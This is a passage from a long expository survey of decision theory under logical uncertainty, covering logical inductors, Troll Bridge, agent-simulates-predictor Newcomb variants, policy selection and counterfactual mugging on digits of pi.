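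Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nearly all the guarantees concern what happens eventually, which is a serious limit for an agent that has to choose on a particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. There is also no computable formula for how long to wait. If there were, we could decide whether any φ is a theorem, which no program can do in general, by waiting until the day by which every theorem's price must have risen and checking whether φ's price has.

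The algorithm also makes no decisions, not even about what to compute. Someone who needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to work on related sentences, because it runs through all its traders in the same way whatever the question.

### Why conditioning doesn't give P_y

Suppose an agent A makes a decision every day. On day n, it uses P_n to compute the expected utility of each action a given "A takes a". Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because the market may price "φ and ψ" above ψ until its prices reflect the meaning of "and". If "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents and ψ cost 1 cent, for example, the uncapped probability would be 1,200%. They also set the probability to 1 whenever ψ has price 0. If "A takes a" has price 0, every possible outcome of a therefore has probability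 1, so the agent can't use these probabilities to compare a with other actions.

Prices close to 0 cause a subtler problem. The guarantees concern differences between prices, but a conditional probability is a ratio of prices. Suppose action 2 leads to a utility of 10, but only after a long computation, as in Slepnev's example of a world that defeats the proof-length limit. The agent normally takes action 1. On day n the market prices "A takes action 2" at 1/n² and "A takes action 2 and U is 10" at half that. Both prices correctly approach 0, but their ratio stays at 1/2, so the agent concludes that action 2 has only a 50% chance of yielding 10.

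A trader who knew the prices were wrong could sell one share of the first statement and buy one of the second. When A took action 1, both shares would become worthless, and the trader would keep the price difference of 1/(2n²) dollars. With one such trade a day, the trader would make about 82 cents over all time.

The trader could instead trade n² pairs on day n. This is safe if the deductive process has already shown that the two statements have the same truth value, and the market must then correct its prices or lose without limit. Before then, however, there is a plausible world in which A takes action 2 and U is not 10, where the trader owes n² dollars. Its possible losses are unbounded, so it doesn't exploit the market, and this argument doesn't guarantee that the ratio becomes correct.

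*Logical Induction* proves that conditioning a logical inductor for T on ψ gives a logical inductor for T with ψ added as an axiom. This theorem does not supply the missing guarantee when ψ is "A returns y" and A in fact returns something else. T refutes ψ, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. Once the deductive process reveals the contradiction, no plausible worlds remain in which a trader could show a profit, so any prices meet the criterion.

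Garrabrant and colleagues expect that, in the days before a false statement is refuted, a logical inductor's beliefs about what follows from it will be fairly reasonable, but they have no theorem showing this.

### Forced exploration

A common remedy is to keep the probability of every action above 0. The agent takes each action on a small fraction ε of days, regardless of its estimates. Decision theorists and machine-learning researchers call this exploration.

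A logical inductor doesn't need a source of random numbers for exploration, because the chicken rule for proofs produces exploration when it is applied to probabilities with a threshold above zero. Suppose the agent takes action 2 whenever the price of "A takes action 2" is below 1%, and otherwise always prefers action 1. Then "A takes action 2" is true exactly when its price is below 1%, so it is one of the self-referential sentences χ_n with p = 1%. Its price tends to 1%, and the share of days on which the agent takes action 2 repeatedly returns to about 1%.

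If T proves each day that action 2 leads to a utility of 10, the difference between the prices of "A takes action 2" and "A takes action 2 and U is 10" tends to 0. The first price has a lower bound and stays near 1%, so the ratio of the second price to the first, which is the conditional probability that U is 10 given action 2, tends to 1.

Exploration sometimes makes the agent take worse actions. Exploring an action that is $5 worse on 1% of days costs 5 cents a day on average. If the action destroys something worth $1 million each time, the average cost is $10,000 a day, and an action that kills the agent leaves it no chance to use what it learned. The agent could explore less over time. If it explores with probability 1/n on day n, it explores infinitely often, but only about 14 times in the first million days. But then the probability assigned to the action tends to 0 after all, and the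 guarantees about differences are no longer enough to determine the ratio.

Slepnev objects to small random deviations because the estimates the agent learns describe the days on which it explored, and a predictor or a copy of the agent may not have explored on the same days.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem (2019) illustrates this difficulty with a simple example. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll under the bridge will blow it up, and crossing is then worth −10.

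Suppose first that the troll counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. An agent that starts out staying at home crosses only when it explores, so the troll blows up the bridge every time. The agent estimates the value of crossing at −10, which is accurate for every crossing it has seen. More data only makes it more confident in this estimate, so it never crosses on purpose and never learns that doing so is worth 10.

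The second version involves no exploration. Here the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Let the agent have a coherent P that gives probability 1 to PA's theorems and a positive probability to everything PA does not refute. The limiting prices P_∞ of a logical inductor are like this. No program can compute them, but Slepnev's 2011 agent also needed an oracle. The agent A works as follows:

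- If PA proves that A does not cross, A crosses. Failing that, if PA proves that A crosses, A stays.
- Otherwise, A conditions P on crossing and on staying, and crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility.

Let φ be the statement "if A crosses, then U = −10". Assume that PA can verify the stated properties of P on the supposition that PA is consistent. Then the following argument goes through in PA:

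1. Suppose that PA proves φ, and that A crosses.
2. A may have crossed because PA proves that it doesn't. PA can check that this proof exists, and that A crosses if it does, so PA also proves that A crosses. PA is then inconsistent.
3. Or A may have crossed because P favoured crossing. If PA were consistent, P would give φ probability 1 and value crossing at −10, below the 0 for staying. So again PA is inconsistent.
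4. Either way the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.

This shows that "Prf(φ) implies φ" is a theorem, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe.

The chicken rule ensures that PA doesn't prove that A stays and that the conditional probabilities are well defined. But PA proves that if A crosses, there is an explosion, and an explosion happens only if PA is inconsistent. PA is therefore inconsistent in every possibility where A crosses. Even if the agent initially assigns inconsistency a probability of one in a million, conditioning on crossing raises it to 1.

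Whether PA is consistent surely doesn't depend on whether somebody crosses a bridge, so we can hold fixed the probability c that PA is inconsistent while comparing the two actions. Crossing is then worth 10(1 − c) − 10c = 10 − 20c, which is better than staying whenever c is below one half. One could defend the agent by saying that anyone who crossed despite a proof that crossing is disastrous would have to be malfunctioning, but that is true of this agent only because of how it responds to proofs.

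It is hard to know which mathematical facts to hold fixed when comparing actions. To cooperate with its twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has to let the twin's output vary with its own, and that output is a mathematical fact just as PA's consistency is. Conditioning lets both facts vary with the action, while a causal decision theorist holds both fixed. Dai's P_y would have to let the twin's output vary while holding PA's consistency fixed, and a good P alone doesn't determine how to do that.

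### Hypotheses that recommend actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what would have happened under another action. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. On day t it picks an option, estimates its reward as e_t, and then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward each day. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions.

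- It does not overestimate in the long run. The average of e_t − r_t has no limiting value above 0.
- It takes every hypothesis seriously. For each one, there are two acceptable cases. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on only finitely many days, or the agent has tested it by following its advice on certain days, and on those days the total reward falls further and further short of the total promised.

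So the agent may turn down a high promise indefinitely only if the hypothesis making it keeps breaking its promises when tested.

The definition implies a lower bound on the agent's average reward. Suppose one option always gives a reward of at least L_t when the agent picks it, and a program can compute L_t efficiently. Whenever the agent tests the hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of L_t, the reward is at least L_t. The second condition then implies that the agent's estimate is at least L_t on all but finitely many days, and the first implies that its long-run average reward is at least the average of L_t.

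This handles several problems that gave the earlier agents trouble. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the agent ends up taking the $10 nearly every day. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one deterministic program, cooperating always yields the reward for mutual cooperation, since the copies also run their tests on the same days. A hypothesis that promises the lone defector's reward fails every time the agent tries it. At the troll's bridge, if the troll cares only about PA's consistency, a hypothesis that recommends crossing yields the promised reward whenever the agent follows it, so Löb's theorem doesn't affect the decision. A troll that blows up the bridge during tests still deters this agent from crossing.

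Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show that such agents exist and can be built with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays what it promised and collects what the decision earns. They also prove that the agents learn to value random lotteries at their expected reward, and do the same for bets on facts that only look random to them. So if a bet pays 1 when some remote digit of pi is a 7, the agent should come to value it at about 0.1. For games between different agents of this type, they prove a "folk theorem", the game theory term for a result that many outcomes are possible. The criterion therefore often doesn't determine what two rational agents will do when they play each other.

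Unlike Slepnev's 2010 agent, this theory does not separate belief from choice. The agent learns which advice leads to reward, so if the rewards change, the test records have to start again. The agent has no beliefs about the reward an untaken option would have given, and nothing in the design serves as P_y.

In exchange, the theory doesn't cover a decision that comes up only once. Its guarantees are asymptotic, like those of logical induction, and testing has the same drawbacks as exploration. An early test that permanently lowers every later reward doesn't count against the agent, because the criterion depends only on the rewards the agent is still offered.

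The agent isn't updateless either. Suppose it faces counterfactual mugging over and over, and each decision begins when Omega announces tails and asks for $100. A hypothesis that recommends refusing predicts that the agent will lose nothing, and this prediction is always correct. The agent therefore comes to refuse almost every time, although a policy of paying would earn more on average. If each decision began before the toss and the agent chose a policy for both outcomes, the reward would include Omega's payments and the agent would learn to pay.

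## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, which became known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. He distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had already discussed. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, but the predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power.

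By computing the prediction, the agent learns whether the opaque box is full. It then assigns that prediction probability 1 whatever it conditions on, including its own choice. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both. But the predictor could work this out with a few lines of reasoning, without running a simulation, so it left the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that predictably took only the opaque box would have received $1,000,000.

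The predictor expects two-boxing, the agent learns this by correctly simulating the predictor, and the agent takes both boxes. This story is consistent, though some readers suspected a contradiction because the predictor seems both to respond to the agent's choice and to stay the same whatever the agent chooses.

### Two limits on proof length

We can trace the reasoning with Slepnev's 2010 agent, which acts on the theorem with the highest utility. Let M be the length of the longest proofs that the agent checks, and N the length of the longest that the predictor checks. Both use the same consistent system T. One proposal in *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid* has the predictor look only for proofs of one-boxing:

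```
def predictor():
    for each proof in T of length up to N:
        if it proves "A() = 1":
            return "full"
    return "empty"

def U():
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == "full" else 0
    return box2 + (1000 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

Suppose first that M is large enough to fit a record of the predictor's whole run. M must then be enormous, because even if proofs used only two symbols, the predictor would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of length up to 100 to check.

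1. T proves what the predictor returns, by recording its run. Let X be the resulting amount in the opaque box, either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. T therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = X" and "A() = 2 implies U() = X + 1,000".
3. To take one box, A would need a theorem that gives one-boxing a utility of at least X + 1,000. T could then prove, from a record of A's run, that A returns 1, and hence that U returns two different numbers. Since T is consistent, A takes both boxes.
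4. T can prove this too, from a record of A's run, so it has no proof that A returns 1. The predictor finds nothing, X is 0, and the agent gets $1,000.

Now suppose instead that N is large enough for a record of A's whole run.

1. If A returns 1, the record of its run is a proof of this within the predictor's limit, so the predictor fills the box. T therefore proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000". The proof is short because it only has to describe the record, so A finds it even with a modest M.
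2. A now acts on a theorem with a utility of at least 1,000,000. If it took both boxes, T would have no proof of "A() = 1", the box would be empty, and U would return 1,000. But T would also prove that U returns the number in A's theorem, which is a contradiction.
3. So A takes one box, the predictor finds the record, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

The two agents differ only in M, and the one that checks longer proofs gets $999,000 less.

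The failure comes from step 2 of the first trace and how A uses it. T establishes the contents of the box separately, by running the predictor, and then keeps them fixed when supposing that A takes one box. The resulting theorem, "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", is true, and its proof is not spurious, because it never rules out one-boxing. The chicken rule therefore doesn't help. But A treats the theorem as giving the value of one-boxing, although the predictor left the box empty only because it found no proof that A one-boxes. In the second trace, A can't find out the contents separately, so it has to work out how the prediction depends on its action.

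### More time or stronger axioms

Slepnev's own formal model, from 2011, gives the predictor an extra axiom that the agent's system is consistent. The predictor can then go through the first three steps itself without knowing X, and positively predict two-boxing.

orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* examines this trade-off between time and axioms. It uses PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. In each of its two cases, one side can search for longer and the other has the stronger axioms.

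In the first case, the predictor searches proofs in PA until it finds one that shows what the agent does, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can't run the predictor, but it can prove that the predictor is right. One-boxing then provably yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The second case swaps the systems. The agent now searches PA's proofs without a limit and learns the prediction, but PA can't prove that ZFC is reliable. The agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor does, so it takes both. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* extends the analysis to systems that can consult halting oracles.

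One commenter on orthonormal's post thought that the agent in the second case might be right to take both boxes, since its formal system does not prove that the predictor's is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing but not that it yields $1,000,000. If the theorem is misleading, one might expect PA to prove both statements or neither.

### The same rule with better information

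In Slepnev's example with the supplied proof, the agent did badly because the supplier withheld the better argument. Here nobody withholds anything, and the agent checks every proof up to M. All of T's relevant theorems are true, and the decision rule is the same in both traces. A larger M only adds true theorems, but the agent does worse.

Extra information can hurt an agent in games, because other players respond to what the agent knows. In ordinary problems, where the world doesn't respond in this way, the agent can ignore any information that doesn't help it. In Slepnev's game of writing down numbers, the person who writes 9 wins because the UDT agent predicts that choice. A passage quoted in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the person's inability to predict the agent to an "epistemic high ground".

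One reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The reply was that the agent can prove this, but its decision rule has no way to respond. Finding the long proof would do no harm if the agent then ignored it. But the rule takes the highest number in any theorem about an action, and this theorem is about which proofs to use.

So a designer can't improve such an agent's inference system alone and expect the whole agent to do better. The predictor reasons about the inference system and the decision rule together, and changing what the agent can prove changes what the rule will do.

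### Is the problem fair?

The optimality results for modal UDT covered only fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's action. The agent-simulates-predictor problem is not fair in this sense. Two programs can both return 1, one immediately and the other after a long calculation that the predictor can't analyse. The predictor fills the box for the first program but not for the second, so the same action earns $1,000,000 in one case and nothing in the other.

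One commenter concluded that the problem is ill-posed because a world should have access only to an agent's strategy (its mapping from observations to decisions), not to the decision theory that produced it. If the payoff also depends on how the agent calculates its strategy, we can make any decision theory look bad by penalising its method.

Another objection is that the extra axiom in Slepnev's model gives the predictor an advantage that the agent can't match. The agent can't have a matching axiom because if each side's system proved the other's consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem both would be inconsistent. This seems right, but the predictor in the traces above has no extra axiom, and the agent with the longer proofs still gets only $1,000.

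On the other hand, the predictor only tries to match the agent's choice, and doesn't reward a style of thinking for its own sake. It treats programs with the same output differently because it understands some of them better than others, as any predictor must if it can't run the agent. By contrast, a world that paid agents only if they chose by alphabetical order would reward a style of thinking, and a utility maximiser could win there only by giving up maximising.

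Predictors like this also seem more realistic than Omega. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Such programmers would probably reason about the agent's design instead of running it step by step.

The strict definition of a fair problem excludes this one, so a theory can be optimal on all fair problems and still get only $1,000 here. That doesn't make $1,000 a good result, because the predictor offers the same terms to every program, and a designer who knew about it in advance would want to build an agent that the predictor could recognise as a one-boxer.

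### A short proof that both sides can find

Nesov suggested that Slepnev's agent might succeed without any changes if there were a short, self-referential proof in favour of one-boxing. The predictor could find the same proof and fill the box. One reader sketched how such a proof might be obtained from Löb's theorem.

The suggestion doesn't work for the unchanged agent when M is well above N. Suppose the predictor found a proof of "A() = 1". A could confirm this in T by checking that single proof, which takes far less space than recording the whole search. A would then learn that the box is full and that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. By the reasoning of the first trace, it would take both, and the predictor's proof would be wrong. So if T is consistent, it has no such proof within the predictor's limit. Giving the predictor stronger axioms doesn't change this, as long as they are sound.

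According to a reply in *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid*, the agent must be changed so that it also searches only for one-sided proofs, as FairBot does. For example, A could begin by looking for a proof that the predictor returns "full", take one box if it finds such a proof, and otherwise proceed as before. Let φ be "A returns 1 and the predictor returns 'full'". If φ has a short proof, each side can derive the half it is looking for, so the predictor fills the box, A takes only that box, and φ is true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, φ has a short proof when both limits are large enough. The agent then gets $1,000,000, and giving it more time no longer does any harm.

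This works, but the designer has written the answer into the decision rule. The agent takes one box because it has proved that the box is full, even though taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more if the box is full. It would also take one box in a world where the box was always full, where it would give up $1,000 and gain nothing in return. FairBot has the same weakness against a program that always cooperates. Nesov originally hoped for an agent that would find the argument without being told which statement to look for.

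### Choosing a policy early

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) replaces the proof search with a logical inductor, the market that assigns prices to statements, and uses it at two stages. The agent acts on day n, and f(n) is a much earlier day.

1. The agent runs the market up to day f(n).
2. It uses these early prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy, given that it adopts that policy, and chooses the best one. A policy here is a program that takes the market's prices on day n and returns an action.
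3. It runs the market up to day n and does what the chosen policy prescribes.

The agent can still use everything it learns between the two days, but only as the policy allows. It also explores, using choices that the early market can't predict, to learn what different policies lead to. The set of policies grows slowly enough for the market to correct its estimates of them.

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor runs the market to some day between f(n) and n. By day n the agent can tell exactly what the predictor will do, but on day f(n) it can't. The early market has learned that such predictors are usually right, so it assigns a high probability to a full box conditional on a policy of one-boxing. The predictor has enough time to repeat the calculation that selects this policy, so it predicts one-boxing and fills the box. The agent later learns that the box is full, but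 still follows the policy and takes only one box.

The details depend on how the predictor responds. If it fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does best by one-boxing only slightly more often than that. At exactly 95%, it would average $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its probability p, a predictable agent averages

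1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1, so the agent always takes one box.

The early market also avoids the difficulty with axioms. An agent that relies on PA can't prove that a predictor using ZFC is trustworthy, and stopping the agent's search early would not change that. A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system from that system's track record.

The same method handles a blackmail problem in which Soares and Fallenstein show that evidential decision theory fails. An agent faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who already knows whether the scandal will happen demands $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because refusing would be evidence of the scandal. But neither policy affects whether the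 scandal happens. Paying costs $100.2 million on average and refusing costs $0.6 million, so an agent that chooses its policy before the demand arrives refuses.

### How early is early enough?

Policy selection needs a day f(n) late enough for the market's beliefs to be sensible, but early enough that the agent hasn't learned the fact it would be better off not using. Demski offers no principled way to find such a day, and for this reason calls the method "just a dirty trick". All his results, like most results about logical inductors, concern only what happens eventually.

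Suppose f(n) is the square root of n and the agent acts on day 1,000,000, so it chooses its policy on day 1,000. A predictor that runs the market to day 100,000 can repeat the agent's calculation, but one that stops on day 500 can't, and the agent may already know that predictor's prediction when it chooses. A slower-growing f would let the weaker predictor repeat the calculation too, but the agent would have to rely on cruder beliefs. Some later decisions may then go badly because the agent committed to a policy too soon.

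Choosing a policy on an earlier day of the market may not help if the agent can already infer the relevant fact on the first day. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But a designer might reasonably start the market with axioms about the agent or its sense data. The agent could then infer that it exists before choosing any policy, and would see no reason to plant.

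Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for problems of this kind at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the market's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise the problems. Richard Ngo proposed another layer, in which the agent uses a still earlier market, from day f(f(n)), to choose how to use the market of day f(n). Martín Soto answered that extra layers give more protection against learning too much, but make the decision depend more on a market with very little information. He thought the problem was unsolvable in general, because solving it would require already knowing which information the agent should use.

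Troll Bridge is a different kind of failure, because no choice of f seems to help. As long as f(n) keeps growing, the early market eventually reflects the argument that crossing is disastrous, and the agent then crosses only when it explores. Demski had not checked this reasoning in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

Policy selection is also only partly updateless, because f determines how much the agent learns before it commits. Demski thinks there may be no single correct account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. The more an agent has computed, the less of the world it sees as depending on its policy. He found no stage of computation that stood out as correct, though some came close to what people intuitively expect. He suggested respecting human intuitions about which facts an agent should learn before it chooses a policy. An agent might give up control to beings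 we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it takes too much into account.

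## Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

An agent that chooses its policy early gives up the use of some mathematics that it learns later. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) isolates this loss by replacing Omega's coin with a digit of pi. Omega says it has calculated that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on an even digit.

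An agent that has not computed the digit can give even and odd a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Once the agent has computed the digit, it knows that paying loses $100.

In Dai's 2009 algorithm, a coin's probability is part of the agent's fixed weights on worlds, so it stays at one half. But the parity of a digit of pi is a fact about how the world programs run, so its probability comes from the mathematical intuition module, whose estimates improve as it computes. The algorithm doesn't specify which of these estimates the decision rule should use. The agent pays if the rule uses the initial estimates and refuses if it uses the latest ones.

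### What Omega has to predict

With a coin, Omega can find out what the agent would do on tails by running the agent's program with the input "tails". If the digit of pi is odd, as the 10,001st is, Omega has to determine whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. It could simulate the agent and tell it that the digit is even, but an agent with enough time to compute the digit can exploit this by paying only if it finds that the digit is odd. This agent loses nothing when the digit is even, because it refuses to pay, and receives $10,000 when the digit is odd, because the simulated agent discovers that it is odd and pays.

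Nesov's Omega edits the program instead. Let Pi(n) be the procedure that computes the nth digit of pi, and suppose the agent's code contains the line "if Pi(n) is odd, give $100". For n = 10,001 the condition is true. Omega replaces the condition with "false" and runs the edited program, which pays nothing, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. The edit creates no contradiction, because it produces a different program. Nesov considered this the same operation as changing the coin's value in the agent's memory. He added that if we treat the index n as random, the problem matches the original exactly, since some digits are even and others odd.

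One commenter asked whether an agent should also pay if Omega's question were about the parity of 0. The commenter decided that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, because the result depends on how Omega edits the code. An agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite itself so that the edited version pays. Nesov answered that the second edit is harder, though he considered this a difference of degree, because knowledge of a remote digit of pi enters the program in one place, while the fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything.

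Dai suggested that the agent could treat the problem as uncertainty about its own code. When the agent calculates that the digit is even, it may be right, or it may be a copy that Omega has edited to get that result, and it can't tell which. It can then pay without supposing that a mathematical truth might have been false. This only works if Omega actually runs the edited copy.

The same difficulty came up in the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later post. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems, so Omega can't settle what the agent would do by looking for a proof. One proposal was for Omega to go by whichever theorem has the much shorter proof. But if somebody found a very short proof of the digit's parity, both theorems would have short proofs, and a reader asked why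 the agent should lose money over that. The counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture is another reason to distrust proof length as a guide.

### Why use the initial beliefs?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supports paying with an argument about successors. Suppose that an agent can't yet compute the digit and has to write a program P, which will have all the computing power it needs, to face Omega in its place. The agent only has to decide whether P pays when asked. Making P pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all accepts, so P will pay even after proving that the digit is even. If the agent would itself refuse in P's position, then it would not choose a successor that reasons as it does. The same argument favours paying when Omega uses a coin flip instead, and one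 attraction of UDT was that its agents shouldn't need to make such commitments in advance.

Dai raised the issue again in 2012 with a bargaining problem. A digit of pi determines whether a paperclip maximiser or a staple maximiser gets control of a universe. Whichever gets control can make either 10¹⁰ of its favourite item or 10²⁰ of the other's. Before anyone computes the digit, an agreement that the winner will make the loser's item is worth ½ × 10²⁰ to each side, while no agreement is worth ½ × 10¹⁰. Afterwards, the winner has nothing to gain by keeping its word. One reader thought the winner should do so anyway, because similar games probably take place in many universes, with the roles reversed in half of them. This reason to cooperate doesn't depend on caring about impossible worlds, but it applies only if those other games exist.

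Logical uncertainty is also hard to separate from ordinary uncertainty. A commenter imagined a locked safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, so that not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not having solved the problem. Another commenter replied that the two can still differ. Someone who opens a box and finds it empty learns which possible world they are in, since the box is full in other possible worlds, while someone who works out a product learns what every working calculator displays in every possible world.

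An updateless agent ignores the first kind of discovery because it only learns its location within a fixed collection of worlds. Computing a digit of pi changes the collection itself, which UDT was not designed to handle. This commenter tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay.

### Caring about impossible worlds

An agent that never updates its initial probability will keep paying even when the parity of the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who pays on a coin toss can say that the payment benefits a counterpart in another possible world, but this justification isn't available for the digit, because no possible world has an odd 10,000th digit of pi. Even Tegmark's multiverse, which Dai recommended as a default, contains only mathematically possible structures.

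*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that a designer might have to give an agent a permanent "logical prior", which would express how much the designer cares about each way mathematics might turn out. The weights on world programs already play this role for physics. The proposal would change the module's role in Dai's design, which was to find out mathematical facts for an agent with settled preferences. If the probability of a digit becomes a preference, the module's later discovery of the digit can't change that probability. Someone must then decide which mathematical statements to treat this way, since an agent that ignored every calculation couldn't work out the effects of its actions. One reader thought the proposal was a category mistake, because agents care about what the world contains, and mathematical statements only describe it.

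In 2025 Cole Wyeth made a broader objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. An agent's first beliefs are usually poor. An ordinary Bayesian with a reasonable prior can expect to correct them, but an updateless agent must keep honouring the commitments it would have made under those first beliefs. Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists disagree on how far back these commitments go. Some include the time before the agent existed, when it could have known only what pure reason supplies. Extending this to mathematics makes the problem worse, because one early mathematical mistake may lead an agent to follow a bad strategy forever, and Wyeth wrote that he "just would not build a robot that way."

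His objection is strongest when the initial probability is a mistake. It is sensible to assign a probability of one half to an unknown digit being odd, and an agent that pays on that basis has merely been unlucky. But suppose the agent's early calculations were faulty and gave a probability of 99.9% to an odd digit, when nothing it knew favoured either parity. It would then accept much worse terms from Omega, and would still pay after learning of the fault.

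### The same coin every week

In 2024 Demski described a counterfactual mugging that never ends. A coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request, based on the same toss, and says it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week that it predicted the agent would pay on tails.

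Standard UDT always pays. If the agent discounts future money so that the total stays finite, the loss on tails and the gain on heads grow by the same factor, so always paying is worth 4,950 times as much as receiving $1 a week. By the hundredth payment, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Demski expected many readers to lose their enthusiasm by then, and to lose it faster if Omega used a digit of pi.

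Some readers saw no new difficulty. One compared the problem to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another asked why repetition should matter more than higher stakes. Demski accepted that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he came to prefer a different example.

Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose overall policy is to update on what they see. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward for refusing is worth more than the $4,950 that a policy of paying earns on Earth, the agent refuses, even though it can see that there are no lizards. An updateless agent can't drop Lizard World from its calculation, just as it can't ignore No-mega, who rewards agents for refusing to pay Omega. Demski argues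 that agents need broad priors to learn, and that a broad prior will contain many worlds like this.

One reader replied that agents that update face the same problem, since one that expects a reward after death for avoiding apples might avoid them all its life. Demski thought the problem was worse for UDT, because evidence about Earth can't reduce the influence of a world the agent already knows it isn't in. Another reader expected worlds with the opposite incentives to cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case, but doubted that they would cancel it out completely.

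### Open-minded updatelessness

One of Demski's remedies is to let the agent's commitments expire. As in his policy selection, the agent acts in week t on its beliefs from an earlier week, f(t), which advances as t grows. If f(t) is the square root of t and the agent learned the digit in week 10, it keeps paying until about week 100 and then stops. If the digit is odd, it also gives up Omega's payments after that week. Demski offered this condition mainly to show what UDT lacks, and didn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

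He also defended a more selective approach. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) had proposed that an updateless agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and then follows the policy that is best according to that prior. Demski also wants the agent to be able to revise its prior when it finds better principles for setting one. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

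Under this approach, the agent still pays on a coin it knows was fair, because learning how the coin landed gives it no reason to think one half was the wrong initial probability. But if the agent has never thought of No-mega and somebody mentions it, the agent can add this possibility to its prior and work out the best policy again. The agent stops paying if it decides that it should have given No-mega a probability above about one third.

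Macé and colleagues show that others can take advantage of an agent like this. In their example, Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The predictor moves first, after predicting how Alice will respond. If she would keep going whatever happens, an ordinary predictor swerves, and she gets 0. If she would give way to a driver who keeps going, the predictor keeps going, and she gets −1. She gets −10 if they crash. Some predictors are crazy and never swerve. If c is the initial probability of meeting one, Alice gets −10c on average if she never gives way and −1 if she is willing to, so she should be willing to give way when c is above 0.1.

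Suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when one keeps going in front of her. If she then decides that c should have been 0.2, she gives way. An ordinary predictor can foresee this and keep going to put the idea in her head. She could avoid the trick by ignoring the new possibility, but then she would crash into every crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues show that no version of open-mindedness can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from such tricks, and they prefer the optimal version.

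They do not say how to set priors over mathematics, so their definition doesn't settle the case of pi. The answer depends on whether computing a digit is more like seeing a coin land or discovering that one's prior was wrong. Demski hopes to find a condition that distinguishes the two, and suspects it concerns uncertainty about which beliefs the agent endorses. Another reader doubted that such a condition could be safe in general, because a predictor could also punish an agent for revising the beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that no such predictors exist.

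### An agent that is unsure of its own prior

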